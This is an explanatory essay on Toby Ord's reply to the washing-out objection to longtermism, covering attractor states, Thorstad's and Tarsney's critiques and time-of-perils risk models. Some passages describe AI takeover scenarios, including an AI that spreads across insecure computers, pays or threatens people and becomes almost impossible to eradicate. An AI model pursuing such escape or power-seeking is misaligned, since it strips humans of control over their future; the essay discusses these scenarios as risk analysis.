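# Toby Ord's irreversibility reply to the washing-out objection to longtermism

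## What is the washing-out objection, and what kind of effect would escape it?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are among the most important features of at least some present choices. Its defenders argue that the Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, and that if humanity lasts for even a small part of that time, most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born. They also argue that a benefit or harm matters just as much in a thousand years as it does tomorrow. The washing-out objection is that the expected effects of present actions shrink towards zero over time, so the far future, however large, seldom determines what is best to do. People can accept all of the defenders' claims above and still raise this objection. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that preventing an existential catastrophe makes a lasting difference, because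 such a catastrophe would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a collapse or dystopia without recovery.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. They count future people in the same way. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for the next billion years, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. To argue that near-future effects should determine our choices, an objector has to find something that reduces a number like that by many orders of magnitude.

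### Fading and cancelling

An action's effects could wash out by fading. The effects of much of what people do seem to weaken and disappear over time, like ripples in a pond. A well-run school makes a large difference to its pupils, a smaller one to their children, and hardly any after some centuries.

Suppose an action produces a benefit b in its first year, and the benefit shrinks by 1 per cent every year after that. The total over all time is

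b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b / (1 − 0.99) = 100b.

The sum is finite even over infinitely many years. About 63b arrives in the first century and about 37b after that. Everything after the first thousand years adds less than half a per cent of b, so the total is almost the same whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or ten billion. By contrast, a benefit that stayed at b every year would add up to a million b in a million years.

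But the total is always b divided by the yearly rate of shrinkage, so an effect that faded by a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent a year would also be worth a million b. The objection therefore succeeds only if effects fade fast, which is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

This 1 per cent is the rate at which the benefit itself shrinks. Economists sometimes discount future well-being merely because it is future, and the sums look the same, but the washing-out objection works even for someone who refuses to discount at all. The benefit also doesn't have to shrink smoothly. If it stays at b but each year brings a 1 per cent chance that something ends it for good, its expected total is again 100b. The philosopher Christian Tarsney writes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the possibility that a lasting effect will fail to last acts like a discount rate on its expected value.

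Effects that don't fade can still wash out if the possible good and bad ones cancel in expectation. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, gives the example of a driver who might crash into the person who would otherwise have founded a world government, but might also crash into her chief opponent. Either crash could change the rest of history. But if the driver has no reason to think a good change of size X is more or less likely than an equally large bad one, the expected effect is 0.5X − 0.5X, or zero.

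How close to even do the odds have to be? Thorstad points out that a roughly symmetrical spread of good and bad outcomes already produces a lot of cancellation. That is true, but a lot may be too little. With odds of 51 to 49 the driver is left with 0.02X, and 2 per cent of an astronomical number is still astronomical. Cancellation on its own defeats longtermism only where it is nearly perfect, or where X is modest to begin with. (Cluelessness is a neighbouring problem. A clueless person cannot say whether an action's total consequences are better or worse in expectation than those of an alternative, and so has no warrant for writing down zero either.)

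Neither thought is new. Tarsney finds a short statement of the worry in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), where Moore says that no rational chooser would be guided "by any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most".

### Attractor states

The best-known reply comes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who both defend longtermism. Greaves also raised the problem of cluelessness in its current form, so she takes the difficulty of predicting the future seriously. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) states the objection as a "washing-out hypothesis". The hypothesis is that the expected difference in value between the available actions at a given future time shrinks as that time gets more distant, and shrinks fast enough that near-future effects tend to contribute most to expected value. This would be true if effects faded or if they cancelled out.

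The washing-out hypothesis is about the effects people can expect when they choose. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be plainly false as a claim about actual effects, since even a decision about when to cross the road changes which people later come to exist. In the 2019 version of their paper, they called washing out the most serious objection to their position and conceded that it holds for trivial decisions, such as whether to click one's fingers.

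Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, an option can be close to the best overall only if it is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. To defend this view, they need only one project a society could fund whose expected far-future benefits are well above the best that money can do in the near term. The effects of most other projects may wash out entirely. They use bednets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, as the near-term standard.

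They offer a way to find such a project. They treat history as a path through the space of all the conditions the world could be in at a single moment. An attractor state (a "persistent state" in the 2021 version) is a region of that space that the world, once inside, tends not to leave for an extremely long time. The effect of acting now will not wash out quickly if three conditions hold: there are at least two such regions, one much better than the other; the world is in neither yet but may settle into one of them in the foreseeable future; and something people can do now changes the probability of its ending up in the better one. The effect lasts because the state persists. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The ball rolls back and forth, and no one can say where it will be in a minute, but if it drops into a hole it stays there.

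If an action raises the probability of the better state by p, and the two states differ in value by d a year and last for L years, the expected gain is p × d × L. Unlike the fading benefit, this gain grows with the length of the future. Even if d is only as large as b, a one-in-ten-thousand change in probability over a million years is worth 100b, as much as the entire fading benefit in the earlier example. If the two states are survival and extinction, d includes the lives of everyone who would be alive at the time, so it may be vastly larger than b.

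Extinction is Greaves and MacAskill's clearest case of an attractor state, since humanity has almost no chance of evolving again. They also count survival as an attractor state, though a less secure one. Some of their other examples involve lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard or impossible to change. For example, a world government might have no rival state to force it to reform, or an authoritarian leader might hand control to a superintelligent AI that held the same goals indefinitely.

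The Effective Altruism Forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that the world could enter some of these states in the near future. We would then need a fairly short-range forecast of whether the world will enter such a state, and some reason to think the state would last. We would not need to predict what life will be like in a million years.

Tarsney breaks the requirements down further for strategies that aim to put the world into some state when it would otherwise have been in the opposite one. He says their value depends on four things: how much better the state is, how far an action can raise its probability, how long the state lasts, and how long its opposite would have lasted. The last is easy to overlook. Constitutional protection for a right may last for millennia, but if the same reform would have come fifty years later anyway, the reformer who won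 it has made only fifty years' difference.

Tarsney finds the case for longtermism robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and does not mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But he also thinks that, on some plausible views about the facts, longtermist projects beat near-term ones only because of those probabilities.

### Thorstad's case for a narrow scope

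Thorstad thinks that in most decisions, the best option given the available information is not one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of every option. He does not deny that lasting effects are possible. He gives three reasons for his view and uses the phrase "washing out" only for the one about effects cancelling out.

Of the reasons Thorstad gives, the closest to fading is rapid diminution. As possible long-term impacts get larger, their probabilities may fall so quickly that the large ones add little to the expected value. If the long-term impact of an action follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, an impact worth more than fifty lives has a probability below one in a million. Thorstad recognises that this depends on the shape of the curve. If an impact ten times as large is only ten times less likely, each tenfold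 step up in size adds as much expected value as the step before it, and the total can become very large.

Thorstad takes his evidence that the probabilities fall fast from persistence studies, in which economists look for very long-lived effects of historical events. Many effects that one would have expected to last did not. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences between the most and least heavily bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies suggest that some effects do last. The slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the hardest-hit parts of Africa to this day, and the plough may have shaped the division of labour between men and women. Thorstad replies that such results are few and disputed, and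 that most of these events also had short-term effects of comparable importance.

This seems to be good evidence about ordinary actions, even very destructive ones, but it is much weaker evidence about attractor states. Hiroshima recovered because people from elsewhere could move in and rebuild, and no historical data set could include a case where nobody was left to do that.

On cancelling, Thorstad argues that someone who knows nothing about an action's long-term value should treat good and bad effects as equally likely, and that weak evidence should change that person's estimate only a little. In his formula, the person starts with an expectation of zero, with variance σ²ᵤ for the true value, and receives a forecast s whose error has variance σ²ₑ. The revised estimate is D × s, where D = 1 / (1 + σ²ₑ/σ²ᵤ). If the forecast's typical error is ten times the typical size of the true value,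 D is 1/101, and a forecast of a thousand lives saved should count as about ten.

Long-range forecasts are probably that poor, or worse. The few studies of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead show mixed accuracy. Thorstad knows of none that test predictions over centuries outside some narrow scientific fields, and most professional forecasters decline to make such predictions. Value is also harder to predict than any single quantity. One can estimate how many malaria deaths a supply of bednets will prevent, but the value of the nets also depends on how they affect population, economic growth and what governments provide.

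His remaining reason is that the existence of an option with a lasting good effect does not help people if they choose only among options they are aware of. For example, one physically possible way to spend $5,000 on preventing childhood blindness may be to treat seventeen particular children on particular days and thereby set the world on a better course, but no donor could know of it.

Thorstad allows an exception for the Space Guard Survey, a group of projects that track asteroids and comets near the Earth, which the United States Congress funded in the 1990s. For about $70 million, the survey has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. The three obstacles are largely absent here because extinction would last, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress knew what it could fund.

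Thorstad calculates a cost of $7 per expected life, assuming one such impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would end humanity, and a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives. Those inputs actually give about $42,000, because he leaves out the rarity of impacts. With 10¹⁵ future lives the cost drops to $420, so the example still works on all but the lowest estimates of how many lives are to come. Greaves and MacAskill, who consider larger asteroids and make different assumptions, find that the survey was twice as cost-effective as bednets even with only 10¹⁴ future lives. The survey was such good value partly because nobody had done it before. On the same estimate of future lives, searching for the large asteroids that remain would be far less cost-effective than bednets.

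Thorstad doubts that the exception covers the risks that worry longtermists most, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, because the evidence about them is thinner, philanthropists may be unable to change the large industries involved, and their efforts can backfire. Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He denies that anyone can be justified in expecting any action now available to have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

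The dispute is partly about how much longtermists are claiming. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal view, which the standard arguments support, from an expansive one, which holds that there are many ways to improve the far future and that these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Thorstad's evidence counts mainly against the expansive view. The minimal view requires only a few effects that last and that people can foresee, and preventing extinction is the candidate that even Thorstad takes seriously.

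## Why does Ord think that preventing an existential catastrophe has lasting effects?

In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin 2017), an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Ord raised the puzzle of how anyone today could do more for a person living a million years from now than for a neighbour. Everyone alive in the meantime will be closer to that person, know more about what the person needs, and probably have better tools. His answer was lock-in. Later people "can't do anything to recover from" some terrible outcomes, but people who live before such an outcome can still prevent it.

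Extinction is Ord's clearest case of an irreversible catastrophe. Later generations can often use better technology to fix what earlier ones broke, but after extinction there would be nobody to invent that technology. Only people who live before extinction can therefore do anything about it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord gives the same reply. He writes that many people agree that future generations matter as much as we do but see no reason to change their priorities. They may think that long-term effects fade or cancel out, or that later people will be better placed to help themselves. Ord answers that if we can prevent existential catastrophes in our lifetimes, then on some issues our actions can improve the whole of the long-term future, and only our generation can take them. He calls protecting humanity's potential one way to have a lasting effect and says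 there may be others.

Ord does not number his steps, but the argument seems to be this:

1. Later people can usually repair or overtake what earlier people do, so most effects on the far future do not last.
2. Nobody can repair an existential catastrophe after it has happened.
3. Such a catastrophe could happen fairly soon, and people alive now can make it less likely.
4. If humanity avoids it, humanity may have a very long future.
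5. So people alive now can make a difference that lasts as long as that future, and later people could not make it in their place.

Ord's conclusion does not depend on most other effects fading. If many other things last too, preventing a catastrophe still has lasting effects, but this no longer sets it apart. The argument also assumes that a long future is possible, which later catastrophes could put in doubt.

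To support the claim that people can lower the risk, Ord told Wiblin that the main dangers come from human action, so humanity as a whole could choose to avoid them. Individuals have sometimes prevented disasters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be on board, overruled him. This is good evidence that one person can help prevent a disaster, but weaker evidence about existential catastrophes, since Ord himself thinks that even an all-out nuclear war would probably not have caused extinction.

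### What Ord means by potential

Ord says that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's potential, meaning all the futures still open to humanity, including those that require technology nobody has invented yet. He compares this to a child's potential, which her parents try to protect long before anyone knows what she will do with it. A catastrophe can count as existential even if a little flourishing or a very small chance of recovery remains.

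In a later interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord added that potential in this sense can only get smaller. Developing industry lets people do things in the next ten years that they could not have done before, but a future with industry was already among the futures that humanity could one day reach. (The interview is sometimes a tempting source for the phrase "washing out", but Ord uses it there only about statistics, where enough data can make one's starting assumptions irrelevant.)

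Existential catastrophes are permanent by this definition, so an event that humanity recovers from does not count as one, however many people it kills. Ord's reply therefore also depends on the claim that humanity could not recover from some of the events we could prevent. Every choice, even a trivial one, rules out some futures, so his argument is specifically about losing access to the best futures, or to almost everything of value in them.

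Ord illustrates the difference with a thought experiment from his mentor, the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one nuclear war, 99 per cent of people die, and the survivors live through centuries of darkness before they rebuild. A historian a hundred thousand years later might regard that war as one dark age among several. In another nuclear war, everyone dies. This war kills only slightly more people, but it also takes away humanity's entire future.

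Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come well before most of the deaths. If an asteroid is on its way, that point is the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect it or begin to store enough food. With climate change, it might come centuries before the worst effects. Only people who live before that point have the special influence, and some who live after it may be healthy and comfortable.

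Humanity might follow a bad path for millions of years, always able to turn back but never doing so. Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential, not an existential catastrophe, because there is no irreversible moment. Excluding such cases fits his reply, since people on that path could still correct it, and we would have no special advantage over them. But the loss could be just as large as in an existential catastrophe. Wiblin said in the same conversation that he thought humanity would more likely than not survive but fall far short of the best it could do. Ord thought we could leave this problem to later generations, as long as humanity survives.

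### How permanent is each kind of catastrophe?

Extinction is the easiest case to explain, because once humanity is gone, no one has to keep what humans value from coming back. Extinction may begin while people are still alive, if a disaster leaves fewer survivors than the species needs to keep going. Estimates of the minimum number range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

Collapse is much less certain to be permanent. Ord defines it as the worldwide loss of civilisation, including writing, cities and law, and counts it as an existential catastrophe only if humanity cannot recover. *The Precipice* gives several reasons to expect recovery. The Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of Europe's people without destroying civilisation there. Civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as domesticated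 plants and animals, and smelted metal in the ruins.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a collapse would count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors were more likely to die out than to rebuild. They would not have to remain in a collapsed state for ever. If they have a chance r of rebuilding and a chance e of dying out in each century, the probability that they rebuild first is roughly r / (r + e).

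Ord argues that humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 2,000 per century. If the survivors of a collapse faced that risk and had even a 1 per cent chance of rebuilding civilisation in each century, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding it before they died out. This favours recovery, but their chances could be much worse on a ruined planet with a small, scattered population. Our species also took about 190,000 years to start farming, and the industrial revolution has happened only once. Ord reports that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at 10 per cent, and he doesn't claim to settle the matter.

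To last, a dystopia must withstand opposition from the people living in it. Ord imagines a worldwide version of the state in George Orwell's *1984*, with indoctrination, surveillance and force so powerful that dissidents cannot find one another. North Korea is a partial example, but it faces threats from outside, and Ord is unsure that such a regime can always survive the death of its leaders. A world state would have no outside enemies. He thinks future technology, perhaps including sophisticated lie detection and genetic engineering, might remove the internal threats as well.

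The lock-in could also be well meant. People might become enthusiastic about an ethical theory that misses most of what matters, teach it to their children, and guard against anyone who proposed another. In both cases the catastrophe happens at the moment of lock-in, even if life goes on much as before.

The evidence that a dystopia could last is far weaker than the evidence that extinction is permanent. No government has lasted even ten thousand years, and Ord's argument requires one that could last for millions. He has to argue that new technology would make such a government possible, which may be true but has not yet been observed.

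Ord also counts loss of control to AI as an existential catastrophe, even if humans survive. In 2020 he estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future. Together these give a 10 per cent risk, the largest on his list. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not predicting extinction, since an AI might keep humans alive because they were interesting or useful to it. What they could achieve would then depend on the AI's goals.

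An AI takeover would be permanent because the AI could hold on to power. Ord imagines a system that spreads across millions of insecure computers, pays or threatens people to act for it, and becomes as powerful as a state, by which time it would be "almost impossible to eradicate". But an AI takeover would not end all intelligent agency, as extinction might. Ord's definition of "humanity" includes any moral agents that humanity creates, so an AI civilisation would be an existential catastrophe only if its future had little value and it would not change course.

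### What else might last?

Ord conceded in 2017 that preventing extinction may not be the only way to have a very large effect on the long-term future. He credited the philosopher Nick Beckstead with correcting some rash early arguments about this. Saving one life can also affect the long-term future, because the person saved may have descendants. It looks tiny beside saving humanity if we count only its immediate effects but count all the future effects of saving humanity. Ord told Wiblin that on a simple model, saving one life when the world has seven billion people might make every later generation larger by one part in seven billion.

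On that model, if extra people add value in proportion, saving a life is worth a seven-billionth of the whole future, exactly as much as lowering the probability of extinction by one in seven billion. Both values grow in proportion to the length of the future, so that length doesn't determine which is better. Ord thought the model reasonable for a past in which population grew exponentially. But if population eventually reaches a limit set by food or space, one extra person now probably makes no difference to the later population, and the effect washes out.

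Beckstead uses the term "trajectory changes" for lasting improvements that fall short of saving most of the future's value, such as making civilisation one per cent better for all time. Ord said it was an open question whether any action of this kind could rival preventing extinction. When Wiblin asked about large opportunities to do good, as opposed to catastrophes to avoid, Ord answered that a true counterpart to such a catastrophe would have to be an opportunity that would never return if we missed it now. He did not know of one, but noted that very little thought had gone into the search.

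Greaves and Tarsney examine some candidates for lasting effects. They expect welfare on Earth to level off eventually, because more wealth does less and less for people and the planet can support only so many of them. Faster economic growth would then bring humanity to the same plateau sooner, without leaving people better off for ever. Starting to settle space earlier, however, could permanently raise the limit on what humanity can do, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Greaves and Tarsney also find it plausible that a philanthropist could do more good by investing money for centuries than by spending it now, despite the risk that somebody seizes or misuses the fund.

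They are much less sure about improving values and political institutions. People have been trying for thousands of years, in competing directions, and there is no clear mechanism that would make an improvement last, as there is for extinction. This seems a serious difficulty, because later people can amend a better constitution.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes two mechanisms that could make effects last. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. People could have an AGI enforce a constitution. Unlike a human official, it could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check its current goals against the originals. The second is space settlement. The distances between stars might allow a group to defend its star system against a much stronger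 attacker, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely.

Earlier and less permanent events could then matter too. A dictator might secure power for only ten years, use those years to gain another twenty, and reach AGI within that time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives no calculation for its judgement that some lock-in this century is "at least as likely as extinction". Software can be copied exactly, but it is much harder to show that one system would gain enough control to enforce a constitution everywhere, or that it would never fail.

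The paper criticises Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its example, new bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

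If P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, the gain from changing P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

If the value of the future without the world government is 100 and we ignore all other risks, the net gain is (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Maxipok recommends the government because the rule includes only the gain of 1 and leaves out the loss of 5.

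The arithmetic is right, but the example is set up so that the loss lasts for ever while the government removes only this century's risk. If the same 1 per cent risk returned in each of six centuries and the government removed it every time, the government would be the better choice. Without it, humanity would have a 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent, chance of surviving those centuries, which is worse than being certain of 95 per cent of the future's value.

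A defender of Maxipok could say that smaller differences in value will disappear because any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach something close to the best possible future. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares very differently. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

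The defender could instead say that everything except extinction washes out. The paper points out that this would not support Maxipok either. It would support preventing the extinction of civilisation that began with humans, which an AI that replaced us could carry on. Anyone who took this view would therefore lose both Ord's reason for putting AI at the top of his list and his case for preventing a permanent dystopia.

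If Ord's reply covers only extinction, he has the best evidence for permanence and can remain sceptical that constitutions or values last. If it also covers dystopia and AI takeover, he has to accept that some regimes could resist change for millions of years, and it is hard to see why only terrible regimes could do so. The surveillance or AI that kept a tyrant's constitution in force could do the same for a mediocre one, so making that constitution a little better before it was locked in would also have lasting effects.

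## Does the benefit last if another catastrophe may follow?

Although extinction is permanent, the benefit of preventing it this century lasts only until a later catastrophe wipes humanity out. In the earlier formula, p × d × L, L is the time for which the better state lasts, so a later catastrophe limits L and therefore the gain.

### If the risk never changes

Ord gave the simplest model of this himself. He told Wiblin and colleagues to imagine that every century brings the same risk r of extinction, and that people can change the risk only in their own century. Thorstad works through the mathematics in *High risk, low reward*, where he gives every century that humanity survives the same value v. The expected value of the future is then

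v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the whole future is equal to that of only four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The probability of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. So the gain is

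fr × v/r = fv.

If every century carries the same risk, halving this century's risk adds half a century of value, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the expected future that people save is shorter in the same proportion. Removing all of this century's risk adds just one century of value.

Ord said that on this model the work is "important, but not overwhelmingly so". A century of life for eight billion people is 800 billion years, so a society that could cut its risk by a tenth would gain a great deal. But Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk by only a trillionth of its original level. On these figures, that action would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

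If we measure reductions in percentage points, reducing risk is less valuable when the risk is high. A one-point cut has a value of 0.01v/r, which is half a century's value when the risk is 2 per cent but only a twentieth of a century's value when it is 20 per cent. Ord prefers to compare proportional cuts, because he guesses that halving a risk is about equally hard for most starting levels of risk.

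Ord also considered work that lowers the risk in every century. If the risk is 50 per cent per century, humanity can expect to last two centuries, and halving the risk raises this to four. If the risk is 1 per cent, halving it raises the expected lifespan from 100 centuries to 200. In this case, halving the smaller risk is far more important, because it adds 100 centuries instead of two. Ord used this result against people who dismiss existential risk because it is small, but he noted that it is also awkward for his allies, who usually argue that the work matters because the risk is high.

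Some real work may reduce risk in every future century, for example by teaching humanity to manage risks in general. But Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by 10 per cent in every future century adds only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by 90 per cent adds 45 centuries. He also doubts that institutions founded today, or their descendants, will still be reducing risk in millions of years. This doubt is the washing-out objection again, because a permanent cut in risk is itself a lasting effect that needs an explanation.

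Later centuries may be worth more than this one. If value grows with the square of time, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk adds almost 50,000 centuries' worth of present value when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent. This growth makes high risk more damaging to the longtermist case, because humanity is least likely to reach the most valuable centuries. Exponential growth is an exception, since even at a risk of 20 per cent, value that grew by 25 per cent a century for ever would make the expected total infinite. Thorstad thinks such growth is implausible, since at 2.1 per cent a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

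### If the risk falls

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. On this hypothesis, the prize for surviving is a long, safe future. Suppose the perils last N centuries with risk r in each, and the risk afterwards is q. The safe future is then worth S = v(1 − q)/q, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

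fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first part is at most v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

Take Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk this century and suppose that people cut it by one percentage point. The gain, in centuries of value, depends on how long the perils last and how safe the world is afterwards:

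| Length of the perils | Chance of surviving the rest of them | Gain if later risk is one in a million per century | Gain if later risk is 1 in 100 per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 3 centuries | 69% | 6,900 | 0.7 |
| 10 centuries | 19% | 1,900 | 0.2 |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| No end | 0% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the benefit to last, the period of danger has to be fairly short and the world has to become extremely safe afterwards. Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

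Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high can call reducing it astronomically valuable only if they also accept a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but later falls. This seems right within his models. But the conclusion is conditional, and even ten centuries of peril would still leave a very large gain. The value of reducing the risk now then depends on how likely the risk is to fall far enough later.

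### Reasons to expect safety

Ord calls the safe condition existential security. In it, humanity would have the wisdom and institutions to avoid endangering itself, would take its time over new technologies, and would keep the risk of catastrophe low. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw a decent chance of humanity starting to organize itself to do this within a hundred years. Five centuries ago the world was too divided to build global institutions, but it is now closer to being able to build them.

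Ord also argued that the present level of risk can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or fail to survive. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Ord himself said that humanity's power is growing exponentially on many measures while its wisdom is, if anything, faltering.

The claim that we live just before the danger ends may seem suspicious. MacAskill has suggested that if humanity may last a million centuries, we should start with a probability of about one in a million that this century is the most important. Ord replied that extinction and reaching security can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out later ones and the early centuries should get more of the probability. About 5 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, which gives him a starting figure nearer 1 in 20. He admitted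 that the same reasoning, applied naively, makes it almost certain that the most important time is already past. The survey article *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* argues that strong action on existential risk does not require the present to be the most critical moment. The table supports this, since the first of ten perilous centuries need not be special.

Thorstad thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united, but Thorstad asks how this would cut the risk from 1 in 6 to one in a million, a fall of about 170,000-fold. China and India each contain over 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does, and proportionally more reason to protect them. Even for a country with only 5 per cent of the world's people, the factor would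 be just twenty. These estimates are too low in one respect, because a single government would also end the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons, and Ord mentions that nuclear planners sometimes counted mutual destruction as an advantage.

Jebari and Adler (2025) examine this possibility in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, using theories of international relations. They conclude that a world system of governance, if one emerges, would significantly reduce extinction risk, including the risks from new technologies and biology. This supplies part of the missing mechanism, but the reduction may still be far smaller than the table requires, and a world system might not emerge in time.

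Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner stronger. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocated its resources optimally would move enough workers and research into safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

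Real societies also allocate resources badly. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which extinction risk makes people discount the future more heavily, so the greater the danger, the weaker their incentive to prevent it. If that is right, high risk could be partly self-perpetuating.

Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence or a determined group of bioterrorists. The distances between stars might give more protection, but settling many star systems would take millennia.

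The largest gap in Thorstad's case is the argument that AI could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. He says in a footnote that he will not address this argument, but others rely heavily on it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects that AI sharing human aims will block threats from AI that does not, and that AI police will be able to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

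Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes ways this hope could fail. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or speed up other dangerous technologies such as bioengineering. Humanity might also get through this time of perils with AI's help and then face another. None of this shows that the risk will stay high, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that it will fall to one in a million.

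### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney asks how low the later risk must be for longtermist spending to beat the best near-term spending. He uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for a later event that ends the difference an action made and is unrelated to that action. Such an event is negative if it destroys the civilisation that the action saved, and positive if it creates a civilisation where extinction would otherwise have left none, for example because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from elsewhere. In the positive case, the earlier extinction would not have ended civilisation permanently.

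He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with a near-term benchmark, spending it on public health in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life saved and 30 years of healthy life per person saved, the public health spending buys 10,000 healthy years.

To estimate the effect of that spending, Tarsney supposes that if humanity spent the next thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise the probability of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in that time. So the million raises the probability of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He intends this estimate to be very pessimistic, since early work probably does far more good than average.

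In Tarsney's model, nullifying events occur at a constant yearly rate r from the year 3022, and the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. Tarsney keeps r constant partly because this assumption is unfavorable to longtermism. He also points out that a hundred years ago people could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so new risks may replace those we solve.

In his steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion healthy years of life each year, for up to 500 million years. For all but the lowest rates, the expected benefit is about

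2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / r = 0.00012 / r healthy years.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, or roughly one event in 80 million years. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may by itself exceed that rate.

In his cubic growth model, humanity spreads through space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in r can raise the expected benefit ten thousandfold. The longtermist option now has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. At that rate, 99 per cent of the benefit arrives within about 75,000 years, far less than a billion.

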